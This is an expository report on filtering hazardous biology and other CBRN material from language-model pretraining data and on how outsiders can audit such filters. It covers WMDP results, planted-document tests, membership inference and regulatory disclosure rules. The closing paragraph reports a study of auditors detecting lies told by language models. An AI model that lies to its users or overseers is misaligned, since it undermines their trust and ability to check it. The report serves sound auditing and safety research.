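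O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared two combinations of these parts. The strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed everything it caught, in both pretraining and annealing. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but also ran the classifier over the annealing data, which cut removals there from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent of documents. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared. The name "weak" is a little misleading, since that filter was just as strict as the strong one for the first 500 billion tokens.

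### The rule for doubtful documents

Even the best definition will leave some documents hard to label. In March 2022, a Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label a story that began with a rape and in which the victim's consent later became ambiguous. Perrigo saw the question in a document that contained no reply. If a developer hasn't given its labellers a rule for such cases, each will make one up, and the classifier will learn a mixture of their rules.

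O'Brien and colleagues told Llama to label borderline text as hazardous, and to lean the same way for technical text about COVID. This fits their general preference for removing too much, but it may have contributed to some false alarms. Text about the pandemic was a common source of them. Even with the classifier in place, the filter removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. It also removed a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer, which had nothing to do with disease.

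Experts can judge a sample of doubtful documents, and the developer can turn their judgments into written guidance for everyone else. The developer decides what to do with the documents nobody has time to examine. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to make strict filtering less of a problem for legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. Their filtered models could still use hazardous facts when given them, so a developer could remove doubtful papers from training and keep them in a database that the model consults only when working for trusted users. The developer would need a reliable way to identify those users. The method does not help with open-weight models, because their users can supply any document they like.

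### What the filtered models knew

To test the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without the filters, each on 550 billion tokens. When a filter removed documents, they trained slightly longer on the remaining data to keep the total the same.

WMDP's biology questions have four possible answers, and a model can get many of them right without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answers without the questions, and all three picked the right one for 405 of the 1,273 items. They discarded those items and used the remaining 868. They also ran a second version of the exam that never presented the four options together. The software calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most likely one as its choice.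 Random guessing scores 25 per cent on either version.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models were at or close to guessing when the answer options were hidden, but did clearly better than chance when the options were shown. This may be because they had picked up some biology from the remaining training data, or because the remaining questions still contained clues. The filtered models might also have done worse than the unfiltered one because they had seen fewer exam questions in training. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered one extra practice in multiple-choice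 questions. Both improved by about two points, and the gap remained.

Filtering did little damage to general knowledge. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects, and the other three general tests cover everyday reasoning and reading. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it. The weak filter's higher average comes mainly from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model. The model may also have lost specialised medical knowledge that none of these tests covers.

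O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with an unwanted subject. Circuit breaking worked better on questions that showed the answer options, but filtering worked better when the options were hidden and withstood retraining on hazardous papers far better.

These were weak models by current standards. The unfiltered one scored 53 per cent on the full biology exam, while other open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored 61 to 72 per cent. The experiment can't rule out that a more capable model could work out some of the removed material from general biology.

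### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic has tried filtering for all four CBRN fields. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built six classifiers. The one that needed the least computation searched for names from a list of hazardous items, and another scored documents by their words and pairs of words. Two compared how well an ordinary model and a model trained on harmful CBRN text predicted a document, on the reasoning that the second model would predict hazardous documents better. For the fifth, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content and asked it to flag violations. The sixth was a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

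They had no labelled documents for comparing these classifiers, so they had language models write some. For the harmless set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful set, a version of it without refusals answered questions from WMDP. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude with the written definition scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so they ran the small model instead and tried Claude as a second check on the documents it flagged.

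In the second check, a model trained on data from the combined filter did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the artificial ones, and that the idea of harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt. Under either explanation, outside experts could have helped by labelling a few thousand real documents, which would have provided a better test. Anyone reading a developer's report therefore has reason to check what kind of documents an impressive F1 score is based on.

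The small model on its own worked better. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered documents and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (±0.4 points each). They found no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

They describe this as a reduction of "33% relative". Guessing would score 25 per cent, so they subtract 25 from both scores before comparing them. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, which is 33 per cent lower.

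Both ways of reporting the result are legitimate, but they measure different things. By the raw scores, the filtered model would give about 29 fewer correct answers on an exam of 1,000 questions. This difference understates the effect, because both models would get many answers right by luck. If each model guessed at random whenever it could not answer a question, the unfiltered one could answer about 116 of the 1,000 and the filtered one about 77. The relative figure reflects this loss of a third, but does not show how few questions the unfiltered model could answer to begin with. It is also sensitive to small errors, because it divides one small number by another. If both scores were off by their full margin of error in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 41.

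The same calculation allows a rough comparison with *Deep Ignorance*. The weak filter in that study removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing when the answer options were shown, and about 84 per cent when they were hidden. The two teams used different models, data and subject areas, so these numbers don't prove that the weak filter was better than Chen and colleagues' filter. Chen and colleagues also don't mention removing questions that a model can answer from the options alone. If some of their models' advantage over guessing came from clues in the options, no filter could have removed that part, and their result would understate the filter's effect on the models' knowledge.

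Even so, the post by Chen and colleagues is unusually open. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that the companies that reported filtering for safety had not described their methods, disclosed how much they removed, or precisely measured the effect. Chen and colleagues report their method and its effect, but not the share of documents removed. They name no outside organisation that helped design or check the filter. The outside expertise came from WMDP, which anyone can download.

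In both projects, the researchers used the same outside material to help build the filter and to grade the result. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist and many of their examples from a collection that includes the papers behind the exam questions. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on answers to WMDP questions, then chose between the finished filters by how the models scored on WMDP. A filter developed this way can do well on the exam and still miss hazardous topics that the exam's writers left out. To check for this, a developer could ask a second group of experts to write new questions from the threat model without seeing the blocklist or the examples. The developer would keep these questions from the filter's designers until the model is finished.

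## Measuring what a filter misses and what it removes by mistake

A new exam measures what the finished model knows, but it can't show which documents the filter let through or removed. Someone has to check the filter's decisions on individual documents, preferably someone who didn't build the filter. This is hard mainly because the target documents are rare.

Lawyers have had a similar problem for years in lawsuits where one side must hand over every relevant email from a collection of millions. Software does much of the searching, and the other side needs some reason to believe it worked. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, set out a step-by-step protocol for checking such a search, and much of it also applies to training data.

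### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer has 1 billion documents, and 1 in 10,000 of them is a target. Its filter removes 95 per cent of the targets (its recall) and 1 per cent of the harmless documents (its false-positive rate).

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 989,901,000 | 999,900,000 |

The filter removes about 10 million harmless documents along with 95,000 targets, so its precision is about 0.9 per cent. A developer could still describe it as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 99 per cent of all documents correctly. A filter that removed nothing would be 99.99 per cent accurate. Grossman and Cormack call accuracy an uninformative measure for this reason.

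If half the documents were targets, the same filter would have a precision of 99 per cent. The false-positive rate can also change greatly with the choice of test documents. The figures O'Brien and colleagues published imply that their blocklist caught about 69 per cent of the harmless documents in their larger test set, a far higher share than it caught in the real pretraining data. The harmless test documents were largely biology papers, rewritten papers and web pages that the blocklist had already caught. These are much harder to tell from targets than ordinary web text is.

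### Agreeing the terms before the test

The checker and the developer should agree on a written definition of what the filter should remove before either sees any results. Otherwise the developer can argue, document by document, that whatever the filter missed was not hazardous.

The checker then assembles test documents that the developer has not seen, because a developer who knows the test can adjust the filter to it, perhaps without meaning to. Rewritten documents need particular care, since the classifier could learn from one version and be tested on another. O'Brien and colleagues prevented this by keeping all versions of a paper in the same part of their data. An outside checker should likewise compare the test documents with the developer's training examples and discard any overlap.

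Two subject experts label the documents separately. Grossman and Cormack's protocol requires the checker to mix documents that the software selected with documents that it excluded, and to hide the software's scores and any earlier labels. They cite research showing that even conscientious reviewers are influenced by knowing whether the software selected a document. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, add that an estimate of recall is meaningful only if the labels are independent of the process under test. Part of O'Brien and colleagues' test set does not meet this condition, because Llama labelled some of the test documents as well as some of the classifier's training examples. If the classifier had copied Llama's mistakes, that part of the test would have counted them as correct.

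The checker should report how often the experts agreed, but the raw percentage can mislead when few documents are hazardous. Suppose two experts each label 50 of 1,000 documents as hazardous, and 30 of those documents are the same. They agree on 96 per cent of all the documents, almost entirely because most are plainly harmless. Of the 70 documents that at least one expert called hazardous, they agree on only 43 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that allows for agreement by chance, is 0.58 in this example, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. A third expert can settle the disputed documents, but the report should still include the original disagreement.

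Grossman and Cormack write that in legal work, two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30 per cent of the time. This is one reason they regard recall of 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with an adequate search. A developer that promises 95 per cent recall needs a definition of hazardous content on which experts agree much more often. It could restrict the promise to documents that two experts both call hazardous, but then the checker should report separately what the filter did with those on which the experts disagree.

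The pass mark also has to be in writing before the results arrive. The written record should state whether the estimate itself or the lower end of its margin of error must reach the mark.

*Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, is a useful official comparison, although it covers tools for online platforms rather than training data. In its consultation, Ofcom had proposed requiring tools to reach minimum scores. Suppliers can score 0, 1 or 5 points on its illustrative audit questions. To score 5 for technical performance, a supplier needs independently verified results, with false positives broken down by type of content and, where relevant, language. The only mandatory measure is the false-positive rate. A training-data checker should not copy that rule, because a filter that removes nothing has a false-positive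 rate of zero.

Ofcom also considered having outsiders test the tools directly, ideally on data that is mostly harmless, as it is in real use. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom decided not to require such tests for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns. An auditor working from Ofcom's questions would therefore judge the supplier's evidence rather than produce new evidence.

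### Why a clean random sample proves so little

The obvious way to look for missed targets is to read a random sample of the documents the filter kept. Suppose the checker in the invented example reads 3,000 of them and finds no targets. If a share *p* of the kept documents were targets, the chance of drawing *n* documents without finding one would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Here, the checker can be 95 per cent confident that targets make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the kept documents.

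0.1 per cent of the kept data is about 990,000 documents, nearly ten times the number of targets in the whole collection before filtering. The checker has learned almost nothing from a clean sample of 3,000, because a filter that removed no documents would also produce one about three times in four.

To show that no more than 5,000 targets remain, the checker would need to read a sample of about 594,000 documents and find no targets in it. At five minutes per document, this would take one expert about 25 years of full-time work. Even then, a filter that had missed exactly 5,000 targets would almost certainly fail this check, because the sample would contain three of them on average.

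Grossman and Cormack's protocol samples 1,600 of the documents that the software excluded from review. If none of them is relevant, they conclude that at most 0.23 per cent of the excluded documents are relevant. Their calculation is slightly more cautious than the rule of three. The 0.23 per cent limit can be useful for a legal collection of a million documents, but in the invented example it would allow for 2.3 million missed targets.

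A low rate of missed documents, meaning the share of rejected documents that are relevant, can be misleading. If 1 per cent of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing still has a rate of only 1 per cent. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) examined a validation method that relies on this rate and found that it gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates of recall.

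### Sampling near the threshold

The checker can use the classifier's scores to look where missed targets are more likely to be. In stratified sampling, the checker divides the documents into bands by score, takes a random sample from each band, and weights each sample's results by the size of its band. The checker samples more heavily from the bands nearest the threshold. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for estimating how much harmful content a platform has missed. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people decide the final labels.

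*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) illustrates the gain with a test of a language model that picked out paragraphs about wages from records of a central bank's conversations with firms. Recall on the full set of labelled paragraphs was 0.950. Estimates from random samples had a spread of 0.034 around that figure, compared with 0.014 for estimates from samples of 60 paragraphs in each of ten bands. But the model classed about 7 per cent of the paragraphs as about wages, which makes them roughly 700 times as common as the targets in the invented example.

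With rarer targets, stratified sampling solves only part of the problem. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 missed targets are among the million documents that scored just below the threshold. A sample of 3,000 from this band would contain about 12 targets, which would give an estimate of roughly 2,000 to 7,000 for the whole band. The other 1,000 targets are spread over 989 million documents with low scores. If a sample of 3,000 from these documents contained no targets, there could still be nearly a million among them. Those 1,000 may also be the most worrying, because the classifier scored them as harmless when they are hazardous.

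If a filter starts with a blocklist, most documents may never get a score. The checker would have to run a classifier over at least some of the unscored documents before dividing them into score bands.

Grossman and Cormack also recommend searching the excluded documents for particular kinds of material that the software may have missed. An expert in hazardous biology might look for a technique by its older name, or for the work of a laboratory that publishes in another language. Such searches can uncover a whole class of missed documents, but they can't produce an error rate because the expert chooses where to look.

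### Planting known targets

Recall is much easier to estimate from documents already known to be targets. The checker collects some, has the experts confirm them, and inserts them into the raw data before the filter runs. The checker then counts how many the filter removed. Before training begins, the developer must delete any that got through.

If the filter misses 15 of 300 planted documents, its estimated recall is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 92 to 97 per cent. If the lower end of the interval must reach the pass mark, the filter would pass at 90 per cent but not at 95 per cent. Planting four times as many documents would roughly halve the width of the interval.

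The checker can then estimate how many real targets remain. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,600 removed documents would contain about 15 targets, which suggests the filter caught roughly 95,000. If that is 95 per cent of the total, about 5,000 got through. The estimate is rough because 15 is a small number, but it takes far less reading than a sample of 594,000.

Planting documents in the raw data also tests all the filter's stages together. If a blocklist catches 98 per cent of the targets and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those, the whole filter catches 93 per cent. Grossman and Cormack warn that people often report the recall of one stage as if it applied to the whole process. Planting also guards against a developer using a stricter filter for the test than for the real data, provided the developer can't pick out the planted documents.

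The estimate holds only if the planted documents resemble the real targets. If the checker plants 300 journal articles and most of the real targets are forum posts, a recall of 95 per cent applies only to journal articles. Documents written by a language model are a doubtful substitute. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that scored best on artificial documents did not improve the real filter. The checker could instead ask experts to find real documents on the web without using the developer's blocklist or examples.

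The planted set should include forms of text that are likely to defeat the filter:

- **Other languages.** A list of English terms will miss most hazardous text in Russian or Chinese. Calling a collection English doesn't remove the problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.
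- **Scanned text.** Software that converts page images into text makes spelling mistakes. If it turns "pathogen" into "pathcgen", a blocklist that looks for the exact word will not find it.
- **Paraphrase.** A lecturer may explain a dangerous method in everyday words, using fewer technical terms than the blocklist requires.

The checker should report recall for each form of document separately, because an overall figure may not show a weakness in one of them. Suppose 50 of the 300 planted documents were scans, and 10 of the 15 misses were among them. Overall recall would be 95 per cent, but recall would be 98 per cent for the other documents and only 80 per cent for scans, with an interval of about 67 to 89 per cent for scans.

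People who write search terms tend to overestimate how much those terms find. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20 per cent. Of the documents they found, 79 per cent were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack note that people often mistake high precision for high recall.

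CSAM needs a different kind of test, because a checker generally can't lawfully hold real examples. The checker could add the hashes of some harmless images to the filter's list of known abuse images and plant those harmless images in the data. This would show whether the hash matching works, but not whether a classifier can recognise new abuse images.

### Finding what the filter removed by mistake

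Wrongly removed documents are easy to find in the invented example, because nearly everything in the removed pile is harmless. About 1,585 of the 1,600 documents that the experts read to estimate the number of targets would be wrongly removed ones. The checker can sort these by subject to see what the model will lose.

A low overall false-positive rate may hide serious damage to one field. If 6 million of the 10 million harmless documents removed were medical, and the collection had 12 million medical documents, the filter would have removed half of the medical documents but only 1 per cent of all harmless text. The checker can also plant harmless documents that closely resemble the filter's targets, such as papers on vaccine design, and count how many the filter keeps.

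Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tested the models on biology separately from more distant subjects. When they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, the models did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

### Three kinds of evidence

Developers filter data to change what a model learns, but document-level error rates only measure how accurately the filter sorted the documents. To measure the effect on the model, developers can train a pair of models, one with the filter and one without, or give the finished model a standard test such as the WMDP benchmark.

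| Evidence | What it measures | Main cost | Can an outsider produce it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level error rates | What the filter removes and keeps | Expert time | Only if the filter is public |
| Paired models | How the filter changes the model | Training a second model | Only if both models, or the data for both, are public |
| Benchmark scores | What the finished model can answer | A little computing | Usually, once the model is released |

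To estimate document-level rates, two experts might each label 300 planted documents, 1,600 removed ones and 3,000 from near the threshold. At five minutes a document, this would take about 800 hours in total. The checker needs access to the training collection to sample the kept and removed data, but not to test the filter on documents the checker supplies.

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that a filter will keep a model from learning a subject. Rathi and Radford point out that some text may help a model learn a subject without being obviously about it. They deliberately made their classifier worse by flipping some of its labels at random, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. When errors were few, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold could compensate for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also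 reduced performance on everything else. Random flips are a simplification, because a real filter may miss an entire topic. *DETER* (2026), which studies a related way to suppress medical knowledge during training, leaves the effect of missed topics unresolved.

Comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data measures the filter's effect directly. Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained without medical documents, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. Their smaller models were too weak for medical exams to show any effect, so Rathi and Radford measured text prediction instead. A developer could compare a small pair in the same way to avoid training its largest model twice, but the result may not hold for the full-sized model. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and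 Radford's models grew, yet they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses.

Outsiders can rerun the comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues published both the filtered and unfiltered models. For most commercial models, outsiders have only the finished model and its benchmark scores. These scores are easy to produce, but they show little about the filter without an unfiltered model for comparison.

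A checker who can get only one concession from the developer should probably ask for a planted-document test. The test takes almost no computing, and the checker doesn't need to see any of the training data. The developer would have to use the same filter version and threshold as on the real collection, and give the checker a record showing that it did.

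## What outside reviewers can and cannot learn about training data

A planted-document test measures how well a filter works on documents the checker supplied, but it doesn't show what was in the developer's own collection. To learn that, a reviewer has to see some of the data, rely on the developer's account of it, or infer it from the finished model. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons for developers to keep outsiders away from the data: competitors could copy a developer's choice of data, publication could expose the developer to lawsuits, and some of the data is private or proprietary. Most ways of giving reviewers access are compromises with these concerns.

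### From a published summary to an open corpus

| Route | What a reviewer can check | What the reviewer still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Whether the developer admits to using a large public dataset or website | Whether the summary is accurate, and how well any filter worked |
| Searches run by the developer | Whether particular texts or web addresses turn up | Whether the search covered all the data |
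| Secure room or enclave | What a sample contains, and how many documents match a list | Whether this is the data the model learned from |
| Full private copy | Every decision the filter made, by running it again | The same |
| Open corpus | The same as with a private copy, but anyone can check | The same |

Since August 2025, European Union law has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they give the model away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must name large public datasets and list the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list fewer. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of each type of data only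 as one of three very broad ranges. They can describe private datasets from third parties in general terms unless the datasets are already publicly known.

The data processing section, where the provider describes how it removed illegal content, is the most relevant to someone checking a filter. But papers on hazardous biology are mostly legal, so a provider could complete this section without mentioning a biology filter. The AI Office, the EU body responsible for enforcement, may check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether specific works were in the training data. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

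Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every training-content summary published by 12 January 2026 and found only five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then. The AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish summaries until 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. Blankvoort and colleagues also drew up 242 measures for grading a summary's quality. Reviewers can use these to find vague or missing answers, but an outsider with only the document can hardly tell whether the provider has left out a source.

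California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets. They must give the sources or owners of the data, say whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and say whether they cleaned or otherwise modified it, and for what purpose. This last requirement addresses filtering more directly than the EU template does, but a developer can meet it in one sentence without giving any error rates. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

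A reviewer who needs more detail can ask the developer to search the data. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could also answer selected questions about training data attribution, which estimates which documents most influenced a given output. The developer could return only the source of each document, not its text. In 2024, they estimated that preparing a model for attribution would take about as much computation as training it, plus roughly a petabyte of storage for 60 billion passages. At the time, nobody had tried this on the largest models.

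If a search finds a document, the reviewer knows it is in the training data, but if the search finds nothing, the document may be absent or the developer may have searched only part of the data. To test the search, the reviewer can also ask the developer to look for texts that are almost certain to be there, such as well-known Wikipedia articles, without saying which texts are the test.

### The inspections at OpenAI

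Lawsuits have produced the best-known inspections of a commercial developer's data. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the company provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software, which OpenAI controlled) on which the newspaper's lawyers and experts could search the training data for the newspaper's articles. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the lawyers said that they and the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of this material, but without the folder structure and file names, so the experts could not use it to trace where the articles had gone and had to redo a week's work.

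The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper's side had requested, and denied that any files were lost. Either way, the reviewers had kept their only working results on equipment OpenAI could wipe. An inspection agreement should let reviewers keep a protected copy of their own code and results, even if they can't take the data away.

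In a separate case brought by authors, the parties agreed to stricter limits on physical access. The authors' representatives could examine the data in a secure room at OpenAI, on a computer without internet access. They could take notes but could not copy the data or bring in recording devices.

These arrangements suited people looking for their own books and articles. Someone reviewing a filter would need different permissions, such as to draw random samples, run a classifier and count the results by data source. The reviewer could do some of this in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only agreed results. The hardware also produces a signed record of which program ran. An enclave keeps the reviewer from copying the data, but it can't show that the developer loaded all of it.

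A full copy of the training data lets the reviewer run the filter again and examine everything it kept or removed. If the corpus is open, anyone can do this and check the first reviewer's work. Researchers develop the tests described next on models with public training data, such as EleutherAI's Pythia, because they need to know the right answers. But an open corpus is still only the data that the developer says it used, and reviewers need separate evidence that a particular model was trained on it.

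### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Without access to the training data, a reviewer can look for traces of it in the model. Membership inference, which tests whether a model trained on a given text, relies on models tending to predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they haven't. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because models also predict clichés and legal boilerplate well.

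*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses a hypothesis test to judge whether a document was in a model's training data. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that it was not. The reviewer rejects this assumption only if the document scores unusually high compared with documents known to be absent. If *k* of *n* known absent documents score at least as high as the tested document, its p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1). A reviewer who flags every document with a p-value of 0.01 or less accepts a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent.

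At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who tests 10,000 documents that were not in the training data should expect to flag about 100 of them wrongly. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 were in the training data and that the test detects 15.6 per cent of those, as Niu and colleagues' method did with scientific papers. The reviewer would flag about 16 documents correctly and 99 wrongly, so about six in every seven flags would be wrong.

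Niu and colleagues split each document into passages, because a model may have retained only a few of them. For each passage, they combine perplexity with other measures, such as how well the model predicted the least predictable tokens. They learn the weight of each measure from a small set of documents already known to be in or out of the training data. They then calculate a p-value for each passage, transform these so that very small values carry great weight, and average the results. A few strongly suspicious passages can therefore raise a document's score, even if the rest look ordinary. Finally, they compare this score with those of documents known to be absent from the training data to get the document's p-value.

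The reviewer uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control false alarms across a collection. The reviewer chooses a false discovery rate *q*, which is the average share of flagged documents that may be flagged wrongly, and ranks all *m* documents by p-value, smallest first. The reviewer then finds the last rank *r* at which the p-value is no more than *rq*/*m*, and flags every document up to and including that rank.

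With 10,000 documents and *q* at 10 per cent, the procedure can flag a single document only if its p-value is 0.00001 or less. If it flags 100 documents, the highest p-value among them can be as large as 0.001. If all 10,000 documents are absent from the training data, there is at most a 10 per cent chance of flagging any, instead of about 100 expected false alarms. This protection requires a lot of reference material. With 999 documents known to be absent, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least 100 documents or none.

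Niu and colleagues also test whole collections of documents. They measure the difference between the distribution of a collection's scores and that of documents known to be absent from the training data, then shuffle documents between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. This test can show that a collection contains training documents even when the evidence about each document is too weak to identify which ones they are.

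### What the tests detect

In three of their case studies, Niu and colleagues tested single documents, picked out suspicious ones from a collection, and tested the collection as a whole. The case study on scientific papers used Pythia-6.9B, whose pretraining data is public. For the other two, they fine-tuned models on artificial educational text and on medical questions and answers. The last column of the table gives the largest share of training documents that the method could identify while aiming to keep false discoveries to 10 per cent.

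| Material | Training | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% | Identified in a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% | About 11–13% |
| Artificial educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 39.0% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 82.1% | Over 90% |

Perplexity alone detected 4.2 per cent of the scientific papers at the 1 per cent false-positive rate, so the new method is an improvement. But even when every paper in a collection had been in the training data, the new method missed nearly nine in ten of them. Testing the collection as a whole worked much better. When half of the papers were training documents, this test flagged about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100.

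This method limits the risk of a false accusation, so it suits a publisher who suspects that a developer used its journals. It doesn't limit the risk of false reassurance, which someone checking a safety filter needs to avoid. Suppose a reviewer tests a set of hazardous papers against a model whose filter caught 90 per cent of them, so the other 10 per cent were in its training data. In Niu and colleagues' tests on artificial text, the whole-collection test detected training data in only 9 to 26 per cent of cases at that proportion, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected if nothing had got through. Those models were also trained on each document ten times, and a document that appeared once in pretraining would probably be harder to detect.

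The guarantees also require reference documents that are known to be absent from the training data and that closely resemble the absent documents under test. When Niu and colleagues changed the mix of reference records in the medical study to include more long answers, the false discovery rate rose above the 10 per cent target in cases where few of the tested records were training documents. Reviewers often use texts published after the model's training as reference documents, since these can't have been in the training data. But such texts differ in subject and vocabulary, and a test may detect those differences instead of membership in the training data.

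The method also requires the probability the model gave to each token, which commercial developers often don't provide. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, devised a test that needs only the model's output. They ask the model for the next token at selected points in a document, first with only the preceding text and then with extracts from similar documents placed before it. The extracts tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text but turn correct predictions into wrong ones on text the model has memorised.

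Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues look for promising ones in phrases that a document shares with the extracts. They test 16 positions in each of 100 documents, twice each, which takes 3,200 requests per dataset. On 11 open models with known training data, the method detected 89.3 per cent of the datasets used in training, at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. This detection rate is much higher than for individual documents because the test combines evidence from a whole dataset. Lau and colleagues used later texts as their unseen datasets, so some of the apparent success may come from differences in the texts.

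The method worked less well on commercial models. Lau and colleagues considered it unreliable on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. On Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the researchers expected the models to have seen scored close to new ones. Those models may predict ordinary text so well that the extracts barely change their predictions. The test also requires the reviewer to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. Lau and colleagues conclude that this kind of evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

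Even with access to a model's parameters, reviewers cannot always tell whether it was trained on a particular example. In *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. They calculated how each example would change the parameters if training continued, since examples the model has already learned from tend to produce more consistent changes. Their method outperformed earlier ones in all seven of their experiments, but at a false positive rate of 5 per cent it detected only 13.5 to 66.8 per cent of training examples, depending on the experiment. It could often tell whether an image and caption had appeared together in training rather than separately, which might help a hospital check whether a developer had used its scans with the matching reports.

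### How much access an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model, more queries or examples, and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the resources each received. "Data" in the title means the queries and examples, and they did not test access to training data.

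One study found that the value of seeing inside a model depends on the auditor's task. To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, the auditor gained more from additional queries and computing power than from seeing inside the model. To detect whether a developer had substituted a false response, access mattered most. An auditor who saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had.

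For lies told by language models, Goyal and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first internal layer the auditor could see. They scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the type of lie it had trained on, an auditor with 3,000 examples but no internal access scored 0.90, one with a single layer and only 100 examples scored 0.92, and one with a single layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. On new types of lie, auditors with full access and all the examples averaged 0.67, and extra access or examples sometimes lowered their scores.

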